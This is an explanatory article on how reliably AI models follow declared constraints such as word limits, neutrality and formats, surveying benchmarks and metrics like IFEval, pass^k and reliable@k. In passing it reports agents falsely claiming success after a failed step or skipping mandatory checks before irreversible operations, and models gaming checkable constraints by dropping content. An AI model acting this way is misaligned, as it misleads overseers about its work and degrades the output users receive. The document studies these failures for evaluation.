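# Can users set neutrality, length and safety constraints on an AI system and rely on it to comply?

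## How a user's constraint reaches an AI model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When people ask them for something, they usually also say how long the answer should be, what format it should take, which political leanings to keep out of it, or what the system must check before it acts. A *declared constraint* is a requirement of this kind that someone states in advance, in words or as a setting. It can come from the user or from an *operator*, the business or developer that builds a product on a model and writes its standing instructions.

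A user can set several constraints in one sentence, such as "Summarise the arguments over rent control, neutrally, in at most 200 words, and flag any legal risk." Anyone can check the length in under a minute, but two readers with different politics might never agree on whether the summary is neutral. The request to flag legal risk is vaguer still, because the user hasn't specified whether the risk is to a landlord, a tenant or whoever publishes the summary. The model needs an interpretation before it can comply.

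### From a request to a text

Software first splits the request into *tokens*, the small units of text that a model processes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token for Claude represents roughly 3.5 English characters, so a 200-word summary takes a little over 300 tokens. The *context* is everything the model can draw on when it generates the next token: the request, earlier turns of the conversation, attached files, the operator's instructions, and whatever part of the answer it has already written. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, and software picks one and adds it to the end. This repeats until a token marks the end of the answer. The choice of token usually involves some chance, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even with the randomness setting at zero.

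No step in this cycle counts words, so when a summary stops at 190 words, it is because the limit in the request and the length of the text so far made an ending likely at that point.

OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout of the context for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. A system message comes first, with details such as the current date. Then come the operator's standing instructions, which most developers call the *system prompt*, followed by the user's request. Special tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is, but the model receives all of it as one sequence. Even the reasoning effort setting reaches the model as text. When a developer sets it to the highest level, the line "Reasoning: high" appears in the system message.

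These words affect the output because of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Anthropic notes that models at this stage are not inherently good at following instructions. Given the rent-control request, one might well continue with a second exam question. Developers then train the model further, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers and the model is trained to produce answers like the higher-ranked ones. After enough of this training, the model is much more likely to keep the summary to 200 words than to run to 600.

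Training only makes compliance more likely, however. Engineers do not code a rule into the model that enforces a word limit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that developers do not directly program models such as Claude. The models learn their own strategies from data, and their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained a model on constraints with adjustable numbers, such as a maximum number of sentences, and drew the training and test numbers from separate ranges. For instance, the limits were 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower than models whose training range covered the test range. It had learned something that worked better for some numbers than for others, unlike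 a rule such as "stop at N", which would work for any N.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, including how they should follow instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target and does not claim that the models already meet it perfectly. Training may lag behind the document or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A strong tendency to follow instructions may serve as well as a rule for most everyday requests, but only measurement can show how strong that tendency is for a particular constraint and wording.

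### Where a user or operator can declare a constraint

| Place | Who usually sets it | What acts on it | Rent-control example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | User | The model reads it | "in at most 200 words" |
| Custom instructions | User, once for all chats | The model reads them | "Stay neutral on policy" |
| System prompt | Operator | The model reads it | "Keep answers short. Give no legal advice." |
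| Verbosity setting | Developer | The model, as a hint | Low |
| Token limit | Developer | Software, during generation | Stop after 350 tokens |
| Output schema | Developer | The model, or software that enforces the schema | Separate fields for "for", "against" and "legal risk" |
| Filter outside the model | Operator or model maker | Software, often after generation | Reject any summary over 200 words |

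Custom instructions are especially easy to mistake for settings because, in ChatGPT, they sit in the settings menu, behind a toggle, and take effect at once in every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes them as anything a user would like ChatGPT to "consider", up to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones. OpenAI also uses them to teach its models to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it", which suggests that it deliberately gives the models some leeway. A user who saves "stay neutral on policy" adds that sentence to the context of every later chat rather than switching on a neutral mode.

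Mistral's *Set custom instructions* explains that Work, a product that plans and carries out tasks, adds the user's saved instructions to the context alongside the prompt and any attached files. These instructions shape how Work communicates but don't change how its tools run.

The operator's system prompt reaches the model in the same way, but users rarely see it, and it generally takes precedence over their instructions. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, for example, ranks system and developer instructions above the user's. A tenants' charity might use the system prompt to tell its chatbot to lead with tenants' rights. A user who asked that chatbot for a neutral summary would not know that the request conflicted with the charity's instruction.

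Agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps using tools, can receive instructions from more places. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) identifies six for agents that write software: the platform's default instructions, the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of reusable skills, project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's own request. Platform developers, tool authors, project maintainers and users each write some of these instructions, and their requirements can conflict.

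Developers can influence the length of a model's output with a verbosity setting or cap it with a token limit. Verbosity can be low, medium or high, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* calls it a hint. In single runs shown there, GPT-5 mini used 560, 849 and 1,288 tokens at the three levels to write a poem about a boy and his first dog. A prompt for a sorting program used 575, 943 and 2,381, so no level stands for a particular length. A token limit makes software stop the output at a fixed point, even if it is unfinished. OpenAI offers no minimum, so a developer who wants at least 200 words has to ask for them in the prompt.

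An output schema is a formal description of the fields an answer must contain. OpenAI cautions that a schema in the prompt only influences the model, but software that enforces the schema during generation can guarantee the answer's form.

Filters sit furthest from the model. OpenAI counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers of a product beyond the model. An operator could add a simpler filter, a program that counts the words in each finished summary and sends back any with more than 200. Nobody can write a comparable program for neutrality, because a person or another model would have to judge whether the summary is neutral.

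### Counting, judging and reading the record

A *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether an output meets a constraint. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write it as a function v(x, r) of the conversation x and the response r that returns 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 otherwise. For "at most 200 words", the function is a few lines of code that split the text at the spaces, count the words and compare the total with 200. The programmer has to decide whether a title counts towards the total and whether "rent-controlled" is one word or two, but after that the program always returns the same result for the same response.

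People can grade neutrality or tone, but this is slow and costs money. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria such as "states each side's case in terms its supporters would accept", can also do it. Checking "Flag any legal risk" takes both a program and a grader. The program can find a paragraph labelled "Legal risk", but the grader needs to know housing law to tell whether the paragraph names the right risk.

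LLM judges are easy to use, but they disagree with one another. Xu and colleagues had three of them (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B) grade the same responses from 14 models on requirements such as tone, persona and scope. A model's score varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94 to 96% of items, but much of that agreement would happen by chance, because about 90% of items pass under any judge. Corrected for chance, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges still ranked the models almost identically. If that carries over to political neutrality, a finding that one system is more neutral than another deserves more trust than a finding that a system is neutral 90% of the time.

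For some constraints, the answer doesn't show whether the system complied. If a user attaches twelve reports on rent control and adds "read every file first", a summary that draws on only nine of them may read just as well. Only a log of which files the system opened, and when, can show whether it followed the instruction. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding unsafe conduct in the records of agents' work, lists violations of this sort: an agent skips a mandatory check before an irreversible operation, takes steps in the wrong order, or reports success after a step that returned an error. The last of these is a good reason not to accept an agent's own account in place of a log.

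*AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing what went wrong in an agent's run, checks the record one step at a time. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies at the current step, and an assertion, which is then either satisfied or violated. For "read every file first", the guard would pick out the step at which the system starts to write the summary, and the assertion would require the log up to that point to show all twelve files opened. A program can check this, but deciding whether the system made any real use of the files takes judgment, and *AgentRx* uses a language model for constraints that need interpretation. Huang and colleagues also used a language model when they scored coding agents on 60 multi-turn tasks. They based the scores on the evidence each run left behind, but an LLM judge still took part in 86.8% of the verdicts.

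### IFEval and its ceiling

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used only instructions that a simple program can verify, which excluded ones such as "write with a funny tone". They argued that human graders were slow and expensive, and that a model grading other models can make errors that mislead people who rely on the results.

Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, including a minimum or maximum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, an answer entirely in JSON (a common data format), no commas, and a specific closing phrase. The team added one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base request and used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts so that high scores would not depend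 on familiarity with one wording, and checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Even so, the programs misjudged some answers. One instruction requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has complied on any sensible reading, but its response fails the check for an exact match because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported a loose score beside the strict one. Under the loose score, a response passes if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions without the bold markers or without the first line. This can also pass responses that break the instruction, such as a 205-word summary that falls below a 200-word limit only when its opening line is removed. On the strict score, GPT-4, at the time one of the strongest models, met every instruction in 76.89% of prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google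 model, did so in 43.07%.

Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, as Xu and colleagues note, and already in 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%. But IFEval's 25 constraint types are public, and some developers train on them. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the Nemotron-4 technical report, which describes making training data from IFEval's list. When they wrote 58 new types, all checkable by a program, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, scored below 50%. Some of the drop surely reflects difficulty, since the new types are harder (one asks for two statements for every question). Even so, a score near 100% on IFEval is weak evidence that a model will follow a constraint that is not on the list.

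Xu and colleagues then took constraints from those 58 types, spread one to three of them over conversations of four to ten user turns, and kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts. The best of their 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded, met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. On average, the models met 37.5% of the individual format constraints, against 90.6% of the requirements about tone, persona and the like. These two figures are not fully comparable, because the format constraints come from a deliberately challenging set, while the others resemble ordinary user requests. Even so, the results suggest that the constraints easiest to check are not necessarily the easiest to meet. For example, a model might keep writing 214-word summaries of the rent-control debate even though a word counter would catch the wrong length every time.

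## What it means to comply with a declared constraint

An output r in a conversation x complies with a constraint c when the verifier v for c returns v(x, r) = 1. The compliance rate is the average of v over a set of outputs. This rate depends on the verifier, so two people using different verifiers can test the same outputs against the same wording of a constraint and honestly report different rates.

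The phrase "at most 200 words" doesn't specify which parts of a response count, and near the limit that choice can change the score from 1 to 0. Suppose a model answers the rent-control request with a six-word heading, a 196-word summary and a closing offer to say more. The summary is within the limit, but the heading brings the total to 202. A landlord who pastes the text into a newsletter box will count the heading and delete the offer, while a student with a limit on the body of an essay may count neither.

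No one can check whether a model has complied with "be brief" until someone defines "brief". It could mean under 100 words, shorter than the model's usual answer, or short enough to satisfy a particular judge, and the model has to pick a meaning too. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of time that architects spend on innovation, and varied only the word for how much. Ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", produced only five different median allocations. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, and "moderately" gave 45%. The current share also mattered. When it was already 75%, all ten words gave 80%. When Tabach asked for exact numbers, the model set exactly those numbers. That task needed only one number, so the result doesn't show that a model can hit an exact word count.

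Some constraints, such as "Flag any legal risk", apply only in certain cases. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for agents, classes such instructions as conditional. The verifier has to look at x as well as r, and someone has to decide how to score the constraint when its condition never arises. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) shows how much that decision can matter. Of 4,123 checkable instructions to coding agents, only 2,053 ever applied to a code change, and average compliance among those was 59.8%. If the untested half had counted as obeyed, the average would have been about 80%. The 59.8% average also describes few individual instructions, because agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 every time and 37.3% never.

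If the limit is 200 words, a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 gives a 205-word summary and a 600-word summary the same score. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded measure instead. Its readout map is a function h that turns an output r into a number, such as a word count or a formality score, and the error is the distance between h(r) and the target. For an upper limit, only the excess counts, so the two summaries have errors of 5 and 400 words.

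A tolerance turns the distance from the target back into a pass or a fail. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) accepts anything from 0.9 to 1.2 times the requested length, or 180 to 240 words for a request of 200. That range is reasonable if the user asked for "about 200 words" but wrong if they asked for "at most 200". Distance isn't useful for some other constraints, such as valid JSON, because a text either meets them or doesn't. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore labels each constraint as binary or continuous in its instructions to the judge, and allows scores between 0 and 1 only for the continuous ones.

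### What the instruction changed

Suppose an operator puts 1,000 policy questions to a model with the instruction to stay neutral, and a grader finds 92% of the answers neutral. The operator then asks the same questions without the instruction, and 88% of the answers are neutral. Compliance is high, but the instruction did little. Its effect is the compliance rate with the constraint minus the rate without it, which here is 4 percentage points out of a possible 12. This is a net figure, so the instruction might have made 70 answers neutral that weren't before and made 30 others partisan.

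Without the second run, the operator would probably credit the instruction with the whole 92%. The runs have to match in everything else (questions, model version, system prompt, settings), because a difference in any of these could produce a 4-point gap by itself. Chance could also produce a gap that size if each run had only 100 questions.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a real comparison of this kind. A project file told Claude Code, a coding agent, to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". With the file in place, 67.7% of 529 functions had the comment. Without the file, none of 524 did. Compliance was much lower than in the invented example, but the instruction's effect was about seventeen times as large. In the invented example, the 92% matters to an operator who needs neutral answers, while the 4 points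 matter to one deciding whether to keep the neutrality sentence in the system prompt.

Some benchmarks choose their constraints by first checking what models do without them. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected constraints from real conversations and ran 100 tasks without each one. They kept a constraint only if each of three LLM judges found that at least 70% of the responses broke it. This excludes "Answer in proper English", which models do anyway. They also dropped constraints on which the judges disagreed too often, such as "Write a creative response". A request for political neutrality might well fail both filters, so we can learn little from a score on such a benchmark about whether models comply with that request.

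### Moving a setting

Someone who raises a setting from low to high expects the output to comply at each level. Each increase should also produce more of the property the setting controls and leave everything else about the output unchanged.

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's texts follow the order of the levels requested. Three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters wrote the same text at five levels of a quality such as humour. GPT-4.1 ranked the versions by comparing them in pairs, and the paper reports the rank correlation between that ranking and the requested one (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). For humour in stories, Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.81 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.92. When the prompt also set a fixed level of persuasiveness, Llama fell to 0.36 and Qwen only to 0.90. Llama scored −0.02 for clarity in arguments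 even when the prompt set nothing else, so its clarity setting had no effect.

Getting the order right is a weak requirement. A model asked for formality of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 could return 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, which are in the right order but far from the first two targets. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the average distance from the requested value. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, asked once and without examples, the distance was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Smaller models given the error of their last attempt often overshot in the other direction instead of settling on the target.

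### Miscalibration and side effects in rewritten texts

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) gave models texts to rewrite, with requests such as "make it longer and slightly more formal". They measured both kinds of failure, changing the text by the wrong amount and making unrequested changes, in the same outputs.

In their framework, every text is a point with four coordinates: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each is calculated with a fixed formula; reading difficulty, for example, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. The team scaled each coordinate from 0 to 1 across the normal range of its source texts, so a length of 0 means 78 words and a length of 1 means 1,509. A request involves three points: the source text, the goal and the model's output.

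*Steering error* is the straight-line distance from the produced text to the goal. *Miscalibration* is the part of that error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. It is 0 when the text moves exactly the requested amount in that direction and 1 when the model leaves the text unchanged. *Orthogonality* measures side effects as the movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total movement.

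Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 and formality unchanged. The model returns a text with difficulty at 0.6 and formality at 0.7. Difficulty rose by three quarters of the requested amount, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3 when it should have stayed the same, and the total movement was 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. The steering error is 0.32.

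The main test combined 64 source texts (news, Reddit posts, novels and screen synopses) with 32 goals each, for 2,048 requests. Each request called for changes to three of the four attributes. Because "slightly" and "much" don't specify an exact amount, the team sorted goals and results into the same coarse bins before computing the errors. The models included GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

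Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing among the four levels at random. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but they barely reduced side effects. The best median orthogonality of any model was 0.718, so the typical rewrite moved about as far off the requested direction as along it.

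That figure probably includes more than a user would call a side effect. If someone asks for a text that is longer and more formal and gets one that is only longer, the geometric measure counts part of the shortfall as sideways movement, even though no unrequested attribute has changed. This can easily happen when a request asks for three changes at once.

But some side effects were clear. When asked for harder text, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Someone writing a public notice might reasonably want plain but formal English, which is the kind of request these models handled worse.

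Chang and colleagues tried three remedies, including better prompts and sampling several answers to keep the one closest to the goal. Better prompts helped models change the text by the requested amount, and more specific instructions cut Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration to 0.444. But side effects stayed high even when the prompt told the model to change nothing else. Sampling worked better. With four attempts, the same small model's steering error fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031, so further gains required many more attempts.

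The third remedy was reinforcement learning that penalized steering error. The team tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, using only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and requesting one change at a time. The mean results were as follows.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, no training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
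| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The untrained model's side effects look small partly because it changed so little. It copied the source text word for word in 135 of 1,024 cases, and a copy has no side effects. Training on the full steering error ended the copying and brought texts much closer to their goals, but it didn't reduce side effects. After training, the gap in side effects between requests that move difficulty and formality together and requests that move them apart shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because side effects on the easier requests got worse, with orthogonality rising from 0.216 to 0.322.

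In one example, the trained model made a news article less formal, as instructed, changing "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". The added filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, and the reading-difficulty score rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would find the new phrase harder than the old one, so part of this side effect comes from the scoring formula rather than from harder text.

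Later work mostly studies steering that adjusts a model's internal activations instead of its prompt, and finds similar trade-offs. *RealControlBench* (2026) compared methods on three models and five kinds of task, including instruction following and control of reasoning length. No method performed best in every case, prompting remained a strong baseline, and gains on the target behaviour sometimes came with lower accuracy. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) estimates how much steering any one of about 50 behaviours changes each of the others.

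*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures side effects as the change from the same model's unsteered output on the same prompts. For most declared constraints, this baseline works better than the source text used in the rewriting study, because a fresh answer has no source text. The comparison is again a matched run, so one pair of runs, with and without the instruction, shows both the effect on what was requested and the side effects on whatever else is measured.

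### Loopholes, refusals and impossible pairs

An output can satisfy a constraint as written and still defeat its purpose. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a one-sentence restaurant review that must use the word "delicious" at least five times. An answer that only repeats "delicious" passes a keyword check and complies by the definition above, but it is useless as a review.

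One solution is to have the verifier check more than the declared constraints. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a training method, passes a response only if every program and every LLM-judged criterion returns 1 and a separate check finds that the response fulfils the user's intent. This catches the fake review, but each verdict now depends on a model's opinion of what the user wanted. The main advantage of counting words was that it didn't require such an opinion.

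It seems better to keep v narrow and to score quality separately. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found that training on checkable constraints raised compliance most for word-level constraints, and that quality fell most on those same constraints. A single score could hide that loss. Responses also became much shorter, which suggests that the model was dropping content to make the constraint easier to meet. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for models that score answers, doesn't settle how to trade compliance against quality. It compares only answers from the same model, so that quality is roughly equal, and leaves out constraints that damage quality most, such as one that makes each word start with the next letter of the alphabet.

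Refusals are also hard to score. "I can't help with that" is short, takes no political side and gives no legal advice, so it satisfies several of the rent-control constraints at once. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests, and 60 of its 80 answers comply. The compliance rate is 80% if refusals count as compliant, 75% if they are left out and 60% if they count as failures. A report should give the share of requests answered alongside the compliance rate among those answers. McMillan did this when Claude Opus 4.7 produced no code in 38 of 150 trials and asked a clarifying question instead. Such a question isn't always a failure, since it may be the most useful reply to a constraint like "be brief" or "flag any legal risk".

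Finally, some constraints can't both be met. No text is entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case, so no output can get a 1 from both verifiers, and failing to meet both isn't evidence about the model's ability. Before scoring any models, Canaverde and colleagues screened for such conflicts. They kept a set of three constraints only if, on at least 70% of tasks, all their judges found no conflict and agreed that at least one sampled response met all three. One success proves that a combination is possible, but it may still be possible after a failed search, because a stronger model might have found an answer.

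In real use, instructions often conflict, and nobody has checked them for contradictions. In some of McMillan's runs, the agent was told to begin each function with a certain kind of comment, but a second file prohibited such comments inside functions. The agent added the comment to 64.1% of functions when the instructions conflicted and 63.7% when they didn't. Every function in the conflicting runs therefore broke one of the two instructions. A test with conflicting instructions can record which one the agent followed and whether it told the user about the conflict, but it can't fairly penalize the agent for failing to follow both.

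## Reliability across repeated requests and rewordings

Suppose two systems each keep to a 200-word limit 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of success on any request. The second always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%. If an operator sends every request ten times, the first system will get all ten right for about 35% of requests (0.9^10), and the second will do so for 90%. A user whose request worked once can be sure it will work again with the second system, but not with the first.

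An average can hide the effect of wording in the same way. A system might comply 90% of the time overall and still fail nearly everyone who phrases the limit in a particular way. Stricter measures score a system on whether it succeeds on every repeat of a prompt, on all of several related prompts, or with the wording it handles worst.

### Repeating the same request

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of AI agents in simulated customer service, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

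pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Say nine of ten summaries meet the word limit and k is 4. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten summaries, and 126 of them avoid the bad one, so pass^4 is 60%. When k is 1, the formula gives c/n, the ordinary compliance rate.

The older measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). In the example it is 100%. It is useful to someone who can generate several answers and keep one that passes a check, but of little use to someone who sends one request and gets one answer.

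In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. Differences in success rate between tasks always raise it above that level, so a large gap means that the agent consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others.

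Newer models still do worse when they must succeed on every repeat of a task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts but completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from 9 points to 30. The tasks require agents to find records and use tools as well as follow written company policies, so a failure doesn't always mean the agent broke a constraint.

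In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, running each task five times. Even with randomness set to zero wherever the model allowed it, agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only slightly.

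### Ten related prompts

People rarely send exactly the same prompt twice. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, therefore gave models groups of "cousin prompts", which ask for similar things in slightly different ways. Their measure, *reliable@k*, gives a test case a score of 1 if the model passes all k prompts and 0 otherwise:

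reliable@k = 1 if v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k = k, and 0 if not,

where v_j is the verifier's result for the j-th prompt. A model's score is the average over test cases. With k at 1 and only the original prompt in the group, this is ordinary accuracy.

The IFEval++ benchmark has 541 cases, each with an original IFEval prompt and nine new ones written by a language model. The new prompts are of three kinds, with three of each. The first kind rephrases the original. If the original asks for a blog post about sleep "with at least 400 words", the new prompt asks for the same post and the same minimum in different words. The second kind adds a distractor, such as a request for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The distractor must be compatible with the original constraints, and the grading program doesn't grade it. The third kind changes the constraint, for example to "around 450 words",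 or changes the task if the constraint has no number to adjust.

Another model then checked each prompt against the code that would grade it. To test this checker, the team had the prompt writer insert errors on purpose. The checker missed 2 of 900 flawed prompts while the team was refining it and 3 of another 3,000 afterwards. The team also repaired some of IFEval's prompts, including one that told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and to use no commas. Such errors matter more here than on an ordinary benchmark, because if 1% of prompts were impossible to satisfy and were spread evenly across cases, about 10% of cases would fail for every model.

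GPT-5 did best of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten prompts in only 78.4% of cases, a relative fall of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, the largest relative fall at 61.8%. The ranking of the models also changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++.

If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of success on every prompt and its failures were independent, it would have passed all ten prompts in about 66% of cases (0.959^10). It passed all ten in about 78%. A 4.1% failure rate over all 5,410 prompts would mean about 222 failures, which would affect about 185 cases if they fell at random. Only about 117 cases had any failure, so the failures must cluster on certain cases. If the new prompts were harder than the originals, the clustering was even stronger. For a user, one failure therefore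 suggests that other wordings of the same request are more likely to fail, and several successes with different wordings are better evidence that the model will handle that request reliably than the average alone.

The 78.4% measures more than sensitivity to wording, because an added distractor or a new number can make a task harder. Dong and colleagues also grouped the original prompt with each type of variant separately. GPT-5 passed all four prompts in 90.4% of cases with the three rephrasings, 88.7% with the three changed constraints or tasks, and 86.5% with the three distractors.

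Reliability also varied by type of constraint. Across six of the stronger models, average accuracy on adding a title in a set format was 99.1%, and average reliable@10 was 96.0%. The corresponding figures were 92.5% and 56.8% for valid JSON, and 79.7% and 38.7% for writing the answer entirely in capitals. On word counts, GPT-5's accuracy was 96.0%, almost the same as its overall accuracy, but its reliable@10 was 88.0%. Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 83.1% on word counts and a reliable@10 of 40.0%.

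For four open models, Dong and colleagues compared ten related prompts with ten repeats of the original.

| Model | One attempt | All 10 repeats of one prompt | All 10 related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Every model's performance dropped more across the related prompts than across the repeats, even though the repeats used a high randomness setting and the related prompts used none. Testing an instruction by sending it unchanged ten times would therefore miss much of the unreliability.

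In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues found that a small change to a word limit can affect whether a model complies. They took 48 IFEval prompts with a word count and varied the wording ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number (from 50 to 800 in steps of 10), which made 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. Any answer that met the first limit would also meet the second, so the model must have written different answers when the number changed. Results were least stable for "around", and the larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too. Both models are small by current standards, so the pilot doesn't show how common this failure is in the best systems.

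When Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rated their confidence that they would follow a prompt, the ratings distinguished successes from failures barely better than chance (0.549 and 0.518, where 0.5 is chance). A system prompt urging models to follow instructions didn't improve reliability, and some system prompts that assigned a persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.

The most recent study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 models 136 families of four related prompts, with six attempts at each prompt. It multiplies the four prompts' pass^4 scores (the chance that four attempts at a prompt are all right) to estimate the chance that all 16 answers in a family are right. The top five models got 96 to 98% of single answers right and averaged 85.8% on this combined measure. If failures were independent, 97% accuracy on single answers would have given about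 61%, so failures cluster here as well.

That 85.8% is not a reliable estimate for word limits or formats, because only 13 of the 136 families test strict formatting rules and similar constraints, and 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the set is harder for AI models than a random sample of simple requests would be.

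### One word count in different words

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, proposed judging a model by its lowest score over paraphrases of each request, averaged over requests. With eleven wordings per request, Llama 2 70B's win rate against GPT-4 was 54.9% using the best wording of each request and 9.4% using the worst. Some of that gap would appear even if wording had no effect, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores is usually well below their average. The worst wording also differed from model to model, so no single list of phrasings to avoid would work for all of them.

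Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, reduced the role of chance by using the same few wordings for every task. Their test suite, WISE, calculates the compliance rate C_f for each wording f over all tasks, repeats and models. Worst-wording compliance is the lowest of these rates, min C_f, and the wording gap is max C_f − min C_f. Each rate covers many answers, so a single unlucky one has little effect on either figure.

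In the main experiment, 13 models were asked to answer 100 short factual questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, three times per wording. A program counted every word in the output. Almost all the answers from two Gemini models were very short, possibly because of the software that collected them, so the main results cover the other 11 models.

| Instruction | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
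| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

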